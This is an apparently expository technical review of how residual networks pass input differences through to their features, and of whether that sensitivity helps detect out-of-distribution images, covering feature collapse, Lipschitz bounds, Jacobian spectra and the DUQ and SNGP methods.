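# Sensitivity of deep residual networks to input changes, and its use in detecting out-of-distribution inputs

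## Out-of-distribution inputs, residual networks and what sensitivity means

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a deployed model comes from the same source as the model's training data. Inputs from that source are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). For an image classifier, an OOD input is usually a picture of a class that was absent from training, such as a picture of an aeroplane given to a network that has only learned to tell cats from dogs. The network can only answer "cat" or "dog", and both are wrong, so its users need a way to flag the picture instead.

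Many detectors use the network's features, which are the numbers a layer outputs for an input. Unless stated otherwise, that layer is the last one before the classifier. These detectors depend on unfamiliar images getting unfamiliar features. In residual networks, a very common design, each block of layers adds its own input to its output. Several research groups have argued that this design suits such detectors because it gives a difference between two images a direct route to the last layer. A network is called sensitive if differences between inputs lead to differences in their features. Whether residual networks are sensitive and whether sensitivity helps a detector are separate questions.

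### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier's last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing each result by their sum. The probabilities sum to one over the classes in the training data, so no probability is left for "none of these". The exponential also turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. With two classes whose logits differ by five, the class with the larger logit gets over 99%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of MNIST handwritten digits, and the top class got an average probability of 91%.

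Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for networks with ReLUs (a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero) between convolutional, fully connected or residual layers. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and acts on each one as a linear map plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually stays inside a single region, where the gap between the largest logit and the others grows linearly with α and the top probability tends to 1. This holds for almost every starting input, under a mild condition on the weights. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have an upper limit. Because the theorem covers residual layers, adding shortcuts does not by itself prevent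 the overconfidence.

Entropy, which measures how evenly the softmax spreads its probabilities, is not a safe substitute. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) found that different models trained on the same data could give the same OOD input low, high or intermediate entropy. A deep ensemble uses this variation by averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks and scoring an input by the entropy of the average or by how much the networks' outputs differ. This takes several times as much computation as using a single network.

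### From features to a score

Feature-based detectors leave the softmax aside. The user runs the training images through the finished network, records their features, and scores each new input by how badly its features fit the record. The score in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) is the Mahalanobis distance. For a feature vector z, a mean μc for each class c and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share, it is the smallest value over the classes of

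(z − μc)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μc).

The inverse covariance gives more weight to directions in which the training features vary little. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) dropped the assumption that each class's features are Gaussian, after their network's features failed a statistical test of it. They scale every feature vector to length one and use the distance to the k-th nearest training feature as the score. In 2021, Mukhoti and colleagues fitted a Gaussian with its own covariance to each class and summed them into a density over feature space. Inputs with low density are marked as OOD.

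The formulas share the assumption that OOD inputs have features that lie away from those of ID inputs. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) still describes this as the core assumption of distance-based methods.

The two usual measures of a detector's performance are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input. Random scoring gives 50%, and a value below 50% means that the detector tends to score ID inputs higher than OOD inputs. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Setting that threshold requires no OOD data.

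In a small example, 20 ID images have scores 1, 2, 3, ..., 20, and five OOD images have scores 7.5, 15.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. The OOD image has the higher score in 7 + 15 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 80 of the 100 possible pairs of an OOD image and an ID image, so the AUROC is 80%. To accept 19 of the 20 ID images, the threshold must lie between 19 and 20. Three of the five OOD images score below it, so the FPR95 is 60%. If the lowest OOD score rises from 7.5 to 12.5, the AUROC rises to 85% but the FPR95 stays at 60%.

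AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a misleading confidence can still rank inputs well. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave the noise images a probability of 91%, but this confidence still separated them from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because most real digits got an even higher probability. Results also vary widely with the choice of OOD images. Sun and colleagues trained one residual network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tried the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances on its features. The Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 9.24% on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) and 83.50% on photographs of places; the nearest-neighbour distance had 27.97% and 47.84%. The Mahalanobis distance was far better on house numbers, but its average FPR95 over five OOD datasets was worse, at 37.94% compared with 29.15%.

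### Feature collapse in two dimensions

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, used the name feature collapse for what happens when a network maps OOD inputs to the features of ID inputs. They also gave a small problem that shows where it comes from. Each input has two coordinates, x1 and x2, both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of x1, apart from a little noise. The best possible classifier uses x1 and drops x2, so training gives a network no reason to keep x2 in its features.

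Suppose the network learns the single feature z = x1. The input (1, 1000) lies about a thousand standard deviations from anything in training, but it has the same feature value, z = 1, as the ordinary input (1, 0). The Mahalanobis distance, the nearest-neighbour distance and the density are all functions of z, so each gives the two inputs the same score, and no threshold can separate them. Any other score computed from z would fail in the same way, because z does not depend on x2.

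Now suppose the network keeps a tenth of x2, so that its features are (x1, 0.1·x2). The strange input maps to (1, 100). Training features have a standard deviation of 0.1 in the second coordinate, so the input is still a thousand standard deviations out, and any of the detectors will flag it.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues doubted that the data alone can determine whether a network should be sensitive to x2. A value of 1000 is alarming if x2 is a medical measurement. But if x2 is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, a network is right to ignore it, and one that doesn't will raise false alarms.

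*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from largely the same group, shows a trained network doing this. The data are two Gaussian blobs in the plane, one per class, surrounded by a grid of unrelated points. An unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a marked point from an empty region landed on top of class data. A network with residual connections and spectral normalisation (a training-time cap on how far each layer's weights can stretch their input) roughly preserved the relative distances between points.

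The same paper also tests how well two detectors distinguish CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers. On a VGG-19, a network without shortcuts, one detector had an AUROC of 49.8%, which is chance level, and the other had 87.6%. On a residual network with spectral normalisation, both reached about 96%. The two networks differ in architecture as well as normalisation, so the test cannot show how much of the gain came from the shortcuts.

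### Sensitivity, smoothness and their local version

The condition that rules feature collapse out limits how much a network f may change the distance d between any two inputs x and y:

L1·d(x, y) ≤ d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ L2·d(x, y), with 0 < L1 ≤ L2.

The left half of the inequality is sensitivity, which means the distance between two inputs' features is at least L1 times the distance between the inputs. The right half is smoothness, which means the feature distance is at most L2 times the input distance. The smallest L2 that works is the Lipschitz constant of f, and a function that satisfies both halves is bi-Lipschitz. In the toy problem, the features (x1, 0.1·x2) satisfy the inequality with L1 = 0.1 and L2 = 1. The single feature x1 also satisfies the right half with L2 = 1, but no positive L1 works because the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) have the same feature value.

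Smoothness alone therefore does not prevent collapse. As van Amersfoort and colleagues noted in 2020, a constant function is perfectly smooth, yet it maps every input to the same output. If a network is sensitive but not smooth, tiny changes in the pixels can change the features greatly, and the classifier generalises badly.

For images, the input distance d is usually the distance between pixel values. The 2021 paper on feature collapse puts a network in front of its distance-based output layer because pixel distance means less for images. The sensitivity bound is therefore stated in terms of a distance that the people who rely on the bound do not much trust.

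Nobody can check every pair of inputs, so researchers often study small steps from one input. For a small step t, f(x + t) is close to f(x) + J(x)t, where J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix that holds the rate of change of every feature with respect to every input coordinate. Its singular values are the factors by which it scales steps along a set of perpendicular directions. Near x, the largest corresponds to L2 and the smallest to L1. For (x1, 0.1·x2), they are 1 and 0.1. For the single feature x1, steps along x2 are multiplied by zero. Directions with factor zero make up the null space of the Jacobian. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that a small step inside the null space changes the features by only a second-order amount.

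The local version is weaker than the inequality. For example, the map that sends (x1, x2) to (e^x1·cos x2, e^x1·sin x2) has a Jacobian whose singular values both equal e^x1, which is never zero. The map is therefore sensitive to every small change in its input, yet it sends both (0, 0) and (0, 2π) to (1, 0). Singular values well above zero at some test images are evidence about small changes to those images, but OOD detection depends on how the network maps inputs that are far away.

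### Residual blocks and their shortcuts

Residual networks were developed to solve a different problem. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that adding layers to a plain network could make it worse even on its own training data. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, their plain network with 18 layers had an error rate of 27.94%, and the one with 34 layers had 28.54%. In principle, the deeper network can always match the shallower one by copying its layers and having the extra layers pass their input through unchanged, but training did not find that solution.

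The remedy was the residual block, which computes f(x) = x + g(x), where g is a stack of two or three layers with learned weights. If the block works best by leaving its input unchanged, training only has to push g towards zero. With this change, the error rates became 27.88% at 18 layers and 25.03% at 34.

The identity shortcut carries x past g and adds it to g(x), which requires x and g(x) to have the same size. Blocks that change the size of the feature map often use a projection shortcut instead, which first passes x through a 1×1 convolution, so that the block computes Wx + g(x) for some learned matrix W. This shortcut can lose information about x, depending on W. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) found that networks with such convolutions on their shortcuts had a higher training error than networks with identity shortcuts, even though the convolutions could have learned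 the identity.

The formula x + g(x) also omits the ReLU that follows the addition in the original design. The ReLU sets every negative entry to zero, so two inputs give the same block output if their values of x + g(x) differ only in entries that are negative for both.

Inside g, a batch normalisation step follows each convolution. For each channel of the feature map, it subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch of images. Afterwards they are fixed values estimated from ID data, so the step scales each channel by the constant factor |γ|/√Var. In the trained residual networks measured in the 2021 paper on feature collapse, these factors reached about 12 and 95% of them were above 1, so g can stretch distances considerably even when its convolutions do not.

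Kaiming He and colleagues designed residual networks to make deep networks easier to train. The argument that the shortcuts also preserve distances between images and keep a network sensitive to changes in its input came later.

### Whether features change, and whether the change marks OOD inputs

If a network satisfies the inequality, its features change whenever the input changes, but OOD inputs do not necessarily stand out. For example, the function f(x) = x satisfies the inequality with L1 = L2 = 1, but distances between its features are just distances between raw pixels, so using them does not improve a detector.

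If every ID test image is within distance r of some training image, and every OOD image is at least R from all training images, then the nearest-neighbour distance in feature space is at most L2·r for ID images and at least L1·R for OOD images. The inequality therefore guarantees a gap between the groups only if R/r is greater than L2/L1. With L1 = 0.5 and L2 = 2, OOD images would have to be more than four times as far from the training data as ID images are. A detector may still succeed when this condition fails, but because of what the network learned rather than because of the bound.

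Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this point most strongly in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained an 18-layer residual network on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and used dogs as the OOD class. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. The features of dogs as a group overlapped with those of cats because the training task had never rewarded telling them apart. This overlap is enough to make the detector fail, even if no two photographs have identical features.

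Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier directly on ID and OOD features from four ImageNet networks, two of them residual networks. It still could not cleanly separate the harder OOD sets from the ID data. They call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method, which seems too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might do better. In a more convincing test, they kept only the feature directions that best distinguished a given OOD set from the ID data, and the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But with one of the networks, directions that suited one OOD set made detection worse on others. So features can contain useful differences that are obscured by irrelevant ones, and a network that is sensitive in every direction preserves both.

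*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the information loss to the classifier's weights, which are applied after the features are extracted. Small weights shrink some features to separate the known classes, but this also discards information that could distinguish known classes from unknown ones. The paper's detector improved when it used the features both before and after this shrinking.

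An ablation in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) comes close to testing the two properties separately. It adds spectral normalisation and a residual connection to a small network trained on five CIFAR-10 classes. With house numbers as OOD inputs, this raised a score based on ensemble disagreement from 0.544 to 0.628. A score that uses no labels rose only to chance level, from 0.456 to 0.505, with the other five CIFAR-10 classes as OOD inputs, and it still tended to rate house numbers as less unusual than in-distribution images.

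The 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced DUQ, a method that encourages sensitivity to input changes through a penalty during training. SNGP, from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), instead used spectral normalisation in residual networks, supported by a theorem about blocks whose learned part g has a Lipschitz constant below 1. Smith and colleagues then showed that the theorem does not cover the networks used in practice. Mukhoti and colleagues also used spectral normalisation in residual networks for their method DDU, but remarked that residual connections already make a network sensitive without the normalisation. Wilson, Fischer and colleagues relied on that remark in *SAFE* (2022) when they chose which layers of a trained object detector to monitor. *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library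 for uncertainty methods, still gives the older explanation, describing DDU's features as approximately bi-Lipschitz because of spectral normalisation and residual connections.

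## How a residual block passes on a change in its input

The usual argument for the sensitivity of residual networks starts from a result that Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues proved in *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018). They wanted a single network that could both classify images and generate new ones, which required running the network backwards, from output to input. They showed that this is possible if the learned part g of every residual block f(x) = x + g(x) has a Lipschitz constant L below 1. Such a g is a contraction: it brings any two inputs closer together. The same condition limits how much the whole block can shrink or stretch the distance between two inputs, and work on OOD detection uses this limit. Smith and colleagues note that papers often cite the result to justify applying spectral normalisation to residual blocks.

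### The bound and its proof

Write ‖x − y‖ for the Euclidean distance between two inputs. If L is below 1, then for all x and y

(1 − L)·‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + L)·‖x − y‖.

The proof uses only the triangle inequality, by which the length of a sum of two vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. The difference f(x) − f(y) is the sum of x − y and g(x) − g(y), and the length of g(x) − g(y) is at most L·‖x − y‖. Adding the two lengths gives the upper limit. For the lower limit, rearrange the same sum:

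x − y = (f(x) − f(y)) − (g(x) − g(y)).

The triangle inequality gives ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ + L·‖x − y‖. Moving the last term to the left side gives (1 − L)·‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖, which completes the proof. The shortcut passes on the whole difference between x and y, and g can cancel at most a fraction L of its length. With L = 0.9, the outputs are at least a tenth as far apart as the inputs.

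Two distinct inputs x and y collapse, f(x) = f(y), exactly when g(x) − g(y) = −(x − y). This cannot happen if g is a contraction, because the outputs of a contraction differ by less than its inputs do.

Neither limit can be improved. The function g(x) = −Lx has Lipschitz constant L and gives f(x) = (1 − L)x, which attains the lower limit, and g(x) = Lx attains the upper one. In an appendix, Smith and colleagues attribute a lower limit of 1/(1 + L) to Behrmann and colleagues. Behrmann and colleagues give an upper limit of 1/(1 − L) on the Lipschitz constant of the inverse, which implies a lower limit of 1 − L for the block. Since (1 − L)(1 + L) = 1 − L² is less than 1, the value in the appendix is always too large. For L = 0.9 it is about 0.53, but with g(x) = −0.9x the block shrinks every distance to 0.1 of its size. The error may come from the inverse function, for which 1/(1 + L) is the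 correct lower limit. It doesn't affect Smith and colleagues' own theorem, which requires only some positive constant.

If the shortcut multiplies x by a matrix W, as a projection shortcut does, the same proof gives a lower limit of s − L, where s is the smallest singular value of W. This limit is positive only if L is less than s. If W maps some nonzero vector to zero, s is zero and the limit can't be positive for any g.

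Behrmann and colleagues recover a block's input from its output z by starting with the guess x₀ = z and repeating xᵢ₊₁ = z − g(xᵢ). Each step multiplies the error by at most L, so the guesses converge. With g(x) = −0.5x and z = 1, the guesses are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the true input, 2. Invertibility is a weaker property than sensitivity. The function f(x) = x³ is invertible, but it shrinks the distance between 0 and 0.01 to 0.000001, and the shrinking factor grows without limit closer to zero.

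### Twelve blocks in a row

A network applies its blocks one after another, so the limits multiply. After T blocks with the same L, they are (1 − L)ᵀ and (1 + L)ᵀ. For 12 blocks this gives:

| L | Lower limit | Upper limit | Upper divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 | 530,000 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹² | 2,200 | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ |

The last column matters most for a detector. Detection becomes harder if the network shrinks the differences that mark an OOD input and stretches others. Multiplying every distance by the same factor, even 10⁻¹², would not change which inputs lie furthest from the training data, apart from rounding errors. The bounds guarantee a gap between ID and OOD inputs only if the OOD inputs are further from the training data than the ID inputs by a factor greater than the ratio in the last column. For colour images of 32×32 pixels with 256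 brightness levels, the largest possible distance between two different images is about 14,000 times the smallest. The ratios at L = 0.5 and L = 0.9 are larger than this, so no OOD dataset could meet the condition unless every ID test image were an exact copy of a training image.

A smaller L fixes this, but L has to shrink as the network gets deeper. If L = 1/T, the limits settle near 0.37 and 2.7 as the number of blocks, T, grows.

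Behrmann and colleagues measured how keeping L below 1 affects accuracy. They rescaled every convolution so that its largest singular value was at most a coefficient c, and checked after training that this had worked. Each block contained three convolutions, so L was at most c³. On CIFAR-10 the error rate was 6.69% without the constraint, 6.78% with c = 0.9 and 8.71% with c = 0.5. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the rates were 23.97%, 24.58% and 29.45%. Setting c = 0.9 raises the error only slightly, but it allows L to be as large as 0.73, and over the network's 39 or more blocks the lower limit falls below 10⁻²². Most later uncertainty methods don't enforce the theorem's condition that L is below 1. Smith and colleagues report that they typically use coefficients between 3 and 6, so 1 − L can be negative, in which case the lower limit guarantees nothing.

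On the images they were tested with, however, the networks with c = 0.9 stayed far from the worst case that the theorem allows. Behrmann and colleagues recovered CIFAR-10 images from the output of the last block, usually with 5 to 20 iterations per block, and the results looked identical to the originals. If the network had shrunk changes in any direction around those images by a factor like 10⁻²², inverting it would have magnified rounding errors in that direction by 10²² and ruined the images.

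### Blocks without the constraint

The shortcut alone does not ensure that a block's output changes when its input does. If g(x) = −x, then f(x) = 0 for every input. Ordinary layers can compute this g. If an earlier ReLU has made x non-negative, one layer can copy x and a second can multiply it by −1. A more plausible case is g(x1, x2) = (0, −x2). The block then maps (x1, x2) to (x1, 0), losing the same coordinate as the collapsed network in the two-dimensional example of feature collapse. Both choices of g have a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and the theorem requires a constant below 1.

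A shortcut makes a block keep x2 by default. A plain layer loses x2 if its weights on x2 are zero, while a residual block loses it only if g learns to subtract it. When the labels do not depend on x2, neither keeping nor subtracting it lowers the training loss, so a residual network may well keep it. It is therefore reasonable to expect shortcuts to help even without a constraint on g, but training could still produce a g that subtracts x2.

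A residual block can keep distinct inputs distinct even when the Lipschitz constant of g is above 1. For example, if g(x) = 2x, then f(x) = x + g(x) = 3x. This makes the evidence from ordinary trained networks harder to interpret than it looks. Behrmann and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 without constraining the Lipschitz constant to be below 1, and found that the largest singular value was clearly above 1 in about two thirds of the layers. They concluded that the networks were probably not invertible. They then tried to recover the input images with 100 iterations per block. This failed completely on CIFAR-10 but worked on MNIST, although the MNIST network was also unconstrained.

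The failure on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence of collapse than the paper claims, because the procedure also fails for some invertible blocks. When g(x) = 2x, for example, the block is invertible, but each iteration doubles the error. So the result shows that some blocks were not contractions around those images, but not that two different images ended up with the same features. A one-dimensional example in the same paper gives more direct evidence. A residual network was trained to turn the interval from −2 to 2 into a noisy cubic curve halfway through and back into a noisy copy of the interval at the end. The paths of different starting points merged inside the network when it was trained without the constraint, but stayed apart when it was trained with it.

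*Residual networks classify inputs based on their neural transient dynamics* (Lagzi, 2018) reports a small experiment comparing a residual network with a plain one, which has no shortcuts, on MNIST images with added uniform noise. Both networks were fully connected, with 15 layers of 1,064 units. When the noise had a maximum amplitude below 0.1, the plain network suppressed it more strongly than the residual one. Above that level, the noise grew quickly in the plain network. The plain network already misclassified images at 0.1, while the residual network began to misclassify them only above 0.5.

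Lagzi interprets this as greater robustness, which sounds like the opposite of sensitivity. The small-noise result fits the idea that shortcuts pass on small changes. But the plain network reacted more strongly to larger changes, so shortcuts did not raise sensitivity for changes of every size. The noise measure also differs between the two networks, since it adds up contributions from all layers in the residual network. The amplitudes at which the networks misclassified images are easier to compare.

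### Singular values in trained networks

Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, looked at trained networks more closely by computing the Jacobians of their blocks. They used two networks trained on CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 and ResNet-110. Each has three stages, with nine blocks per stage in the smaller network and 18 in the larger one, and the feature map changes size between stages. In these networks a ReLU follows the addition, so the Jacobian of a block is

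J = D(I + M),

where I is the identity matrix, M is the Jacobian of g, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every entry that the ReLU lets through and a 0 for every entry that it removes.

Most singular values of the ordinary blocks were 1, so the plot of sorted values had a long flat stretch at that height. A fair number of values were above 1, others were below it, and some were 0. The zeros are expected, because every 0 in D sets a row of J to 0. The curves for five different test images were nearly identical.

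The flat stretch may occur because g responds to only r independent directions out of n. M would then have rank r, and at least n − 2r singular values of I + M would be exactly 1, since most directions pass along the shortcut unchanged. One test by Rothauge and colleagues is consistent with this: when they multiplied the shortcut by a factor α, the flat stretch moved to α, but the rest of the curve did not scale with it.

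Whether a shortcut puts most singular values at 1 also depends on the weights in g. Replacing a block's trained weights with random noise of the same overall size removed the flat stretch, and the stretch was widest for an equal mixture of noise and trained weights.

The Jacobian of a whole stage is the product of its blocks' Jacobians. It lacked the flat stretch of singular values near 1 found in single blocks, and had a few very large singular values instead. Blocks that each leave most directions unchanged can together change nearly all of them. For example, if each of nine blocks changes a different tenth of the directions, only one tenth passes through all nine unchanged. The blocks that reduce the feature map at the start of the second and third stages had no large group of singular values near 1 even on their own. Within the third stage, which is the nearest to the features that most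 OOD detectors use, the number of singular values at 1 fell sharply from block to block and the number of zeros rose.

Rothauge and colleagues then tracked uniform random noise and adversarial perturbations through ResNet-110, using ten images. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed from the network's gradients to make the network misclassify it. They scaled the noise to the size of the adversarial perturbation. Both mostly grew in the first two stages, the adversarial perturbation faster. In the third stage, the noise shrank, while the adversarial perturbation grew sharply over the last few blocks.

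The jump seems odd at first, since fewer directions have singular values above 1 at that point. The explanation lies in how a Jacobian acts on a small step t. If aₖ is the component of t along the k-th singular direction and σₖ the corresponding singular value, then

‖Jt‖² = a₁²σ₁² + a₂²σ₂² + a₃²σ₃² + ...

A single large σₖ is enough if t points mostly along its direction. In the final block, the adversarial change lined up with the direction of the largest singular value much more closely than it had in earlier blocks, while the random noise did not. The paper leaves open how much of this is due to the attack used, the fast gradient sign method. But the same stage affected two equally large changes to the same image in opposite ways because their directions differed.

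### The Jacobian before training

There is also a mathematical theory of the Jacobian of an entire residual network, though it applies to random weights. Tarnowski, Warchoł and colleagues (2019) studied this Jacobian in *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* because of its role in training. Training sends gradients backwards through the network by multiplying them by the transpose of the Jacobian, which has the same singular values as the Jacobian. If these values are far from 1, the gradients explode or vanish. In the favourable case, called dynamical isometry, all singular values of the Jacobian from input to output stay close to 1 however deep the network is.

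The model has T blocks of constant width N, and each computes x + φ(Wx + b), where φ is the activation function, such as a ReLU. The entries of W are random with variance σ²/(NT), so the weights get smaller as the network gets deeper. When N and T are large, the distribution of singular values depends on a single number c, which is σ² times the average squared slope of φ. For a ReLU, whose slope is 0 half of the time and 1 otherwise, c = σ²/2. With q = √(c(2 + c)), the squared singular values lie between

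(1 + c − q)·e^(−q) and (1 + c + q)·e^q.

At c = 0 the singular values are all 1. They run from about 0.60 to 1.66 at c = 0.125, the value used in the experiments, and from about 0.22 to 4.6 at c = 1. For large c the smallest becomes exponentially small, so even in this model a shortcut does not keep a network sensitive if the weights start out too large. Simulations with a width of 500 matched the theory with as few as 10 blocks. With c held at 0.125 and CIFAR-10 images as inputs, the distribution of the singular values was the same for 10 and 20 blocks and for all the activation functions tested.

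The theorem of Behrmann and colleagues allows far more stretching and shrinking than these random blocks produce. Take 100 blocks with ReLUs and c = 0.125, so that σ = 0.5. The largest singular value of a wide random matrix of this kind is about 2σ/√T = 0.1, so the theorem applies with L = 0.1. It limits the stretching to between 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. The actual singular values at a given input lie between 0.60 and 1.66. The theorem's range is so much wider because it must cover the cases where all 100 blocks stretch, or all shrink, the same difference as much as possible. Independent random blocks change the difference in unrelated directions, and these changes largely offset one another.

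Training removes that independence, since all blocks adjust to the same labels. The model also leaves out convolutions and changes of size. The paper shows that its equation still holds with batch normalisation, but does not work out how c then changes from layer to layer. Rothauge and colleagues found a few very large singular values for whole stages, which suggests that trained networks are far from isometry.

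Other work on training also describes how shortcuts affect singular values. *Field theory for optimal signal propagation in ResNets* (2023) cites a result by Zaeemzadeh and colleagues that shortcuts preserve the size of gradients by moving singular values closer to 1. *On skip connections and normalisation layers in deep optimisation* (2022) shows that adding the identity to a random 500×500 matrix shifts its singular values upwards. According to the paper, a few small singular values may remain, but they rarely matter because a gradient shrinks the most only if it lines up exactly with the directions that have the smallest singular values.

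*Conjugate Learning Theory* (Qi, 2026) examines how strongly a network's output depends on the weights of an early block. This dependence contains the product of the Jacobians of all later blocks, which decays exponentially with depth in a plain network with small Jacobians. Shortcuts change each factor M in the product to I + M. According to Qi's proposition, this lessens the decay, and if all singular values of I + M are above 1, extra depth increases both the largest and the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that Qi uses to measure how easily a network trains.

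Qi calls the condition on the singular values mild and says that standard blocks with ReLUs satisfy it, but Rothauge and colleagues measured singular values below 1, and even zeros, in every stage. The argument for the other part is also loose, because it treats I + M as roughly equal to I on the grounds that the entries of M are small. A matrix with small entries can still have large singular values. For example, no entry of the random 500×500 matrix in the 2022 paper exceeds 0.045, but its largest singular value is about 1.15.

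*Generalized Convexity and Smoothness via Conjugate Duality* (2026) makes a more cautious claim about the same kind of matrix. It proves that shortcuts allow the largest eigenvalue to grow with depth, but relies on "empirical observation" for the smallest. Both papers study changes in the weights, whereas sensitivity concerns changes in the input. Even if the results carried over, the largest eigenvalue would be the wrong one to control, because sensitivity depends on the direction the network shrinks the most.

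*JPmHC Dynamical Isometry via Orthogonal Hyper-Connections* (2026) studies newer networks in which the shortcut is a matrix that mixes several parallel streams of features. The theory is harder still for these networks, because the distribution of singular values for the whole network no longer follows from those of its layers, as it does with ordinary shortcuts. Well-behaved blocks are therefore weaker evidence that the whole network is well behaved.

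### Average sensitivity and particular inputs

Most of these results describe a typical direction. For a small step from an input in a random direction, the expected squared change in the features equals the squared length of the step times the average of the Jacobian's squared singular values, counting a zero for every input direction that does not affect the features. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, almost every random step comes close to this average. Suppose an input has 1,000 dimensions and the Jacobian has 990 singular values of 1 and ten of 0. A random step then loses about 0.5% of its length, so the network looks almost perfectly sensitive, even though a small step within the ten directions with singular value 0 does not change the features.

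An OOD image may differ from the training images in exactly the details that training never rewarded, as with the dogs whose features overlapped with those of cats in Li and colleagues' test. Because this difference is not a random direction, the argument that bad alignment is improbable does not transfer to OOD inputs, though it is sensible for gradients at the start of training. A deliberate search can also find changes that are closely aligned with a special direction. Rothauge and colleagues' adversarial perturbations lined up with a direction that the network amplifies. Smith and colleagues instead searched for changes that the network shrinks, and found pairs of clearly different images with nearly the same features.

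A Jacobian also describes only the effect of small steps, and an OOD image can be far from the training images. The total change in the features is the sum of many small changes along the line from a training image to an OOD image. These changes can point in different directions and cancel, even if each is large relative to its step. For a single block with L below 1, the theorem rules out complete cancellation. If v = y − x, the inner product of v with f(y) − f(x) is at least (1 − L)·‖v‖², so every part of the line contributes some movement in the direction of v.

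An average close to 1 makes it likely that a network responds to most arbitrary changes to an image, so it is some evidence against wholesale collapse. It is much weaker evidence about a given unfamiliar class, and one has to measure that class's features to find out how the network treats it. The average should be most reliable for small random noise, but even noise shrank in the last stage of Rothauge and colleagues' network.

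## DUQ and SNGP: training a network to keep distant inputs apart

Two methods from 2020 enforce sensitivity during training. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) adds a penalty to the training loss, and SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) caps the weights of a residual network. Both also replace the softmax layer with one that measures distance between features, because an output layer that ignores distance would make little use of features that keep inputs apart. The original tests used small image datasets and one text classifier, so their scores are not evidence of what current detectors can do.

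### Class centroids and the kernel distance

In DUQ, van Amersfoort and colleagues give each class c a centroid e_c, a point near which the class's training images should land. The network turns an input x into features f(x), and a learned matrix W_c maps them into the space of the centroid. The score of the class is

K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)),

where n is the number of coordinates and σ, the length scale, controls how fast the score falls with distance. The score is 1 at the centroid and approaches 0 far away from it. With σ = 0.1, the value used in the image experiments, an input that misses the centroid by 0.1 in every coordinate scores 0.61, and one that misses by 0.3 scores 0.01.

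DUQ predicts the class with the highest score and treats an input as OOD if that score is low. Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores need not sum to one, so an input can be far from every class. The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, with a target score of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

Each centroid is a running average of the vectors W_c f(x) for its class's training images. Researchers tried similar networks in the 1990s but abandoned them, partly because the centroids were unstable during training. With running averages and the new loss, DUQ without its penalty matched a softmax network's 92.4% accuracy on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing.

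### The gradient penalty

This loss says nothing about where unfamiliar inputs should land. In the two-dimensional toy problem, a network that drops x2 gives the strange input (1, 1000) the same class scores as (1, 0). To discourage this, van Amersfoort and colleagues add the term

λ·(‖∇ₓ Σ K_c‖² − 1)²,

where λ is a weight and ∇ₓ Σ K_c is the gradient of the summed class scores, meaning the rate at which the sum changes with each input coordinate. The term is zero only when the gradient has length 1. The penalty is two-sided, since it grows when the sum reacts too little as well as when it reacts too much. A one-sided penalty, which acts only on gradients longer than 1, enforces smoothness alone.

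On the "two moons" dataset, two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, a network trained with the two-sided penalty was confident only near the training points. With the one-sided penalty or no penalty, regions of high confidence extended into areas with no training data.

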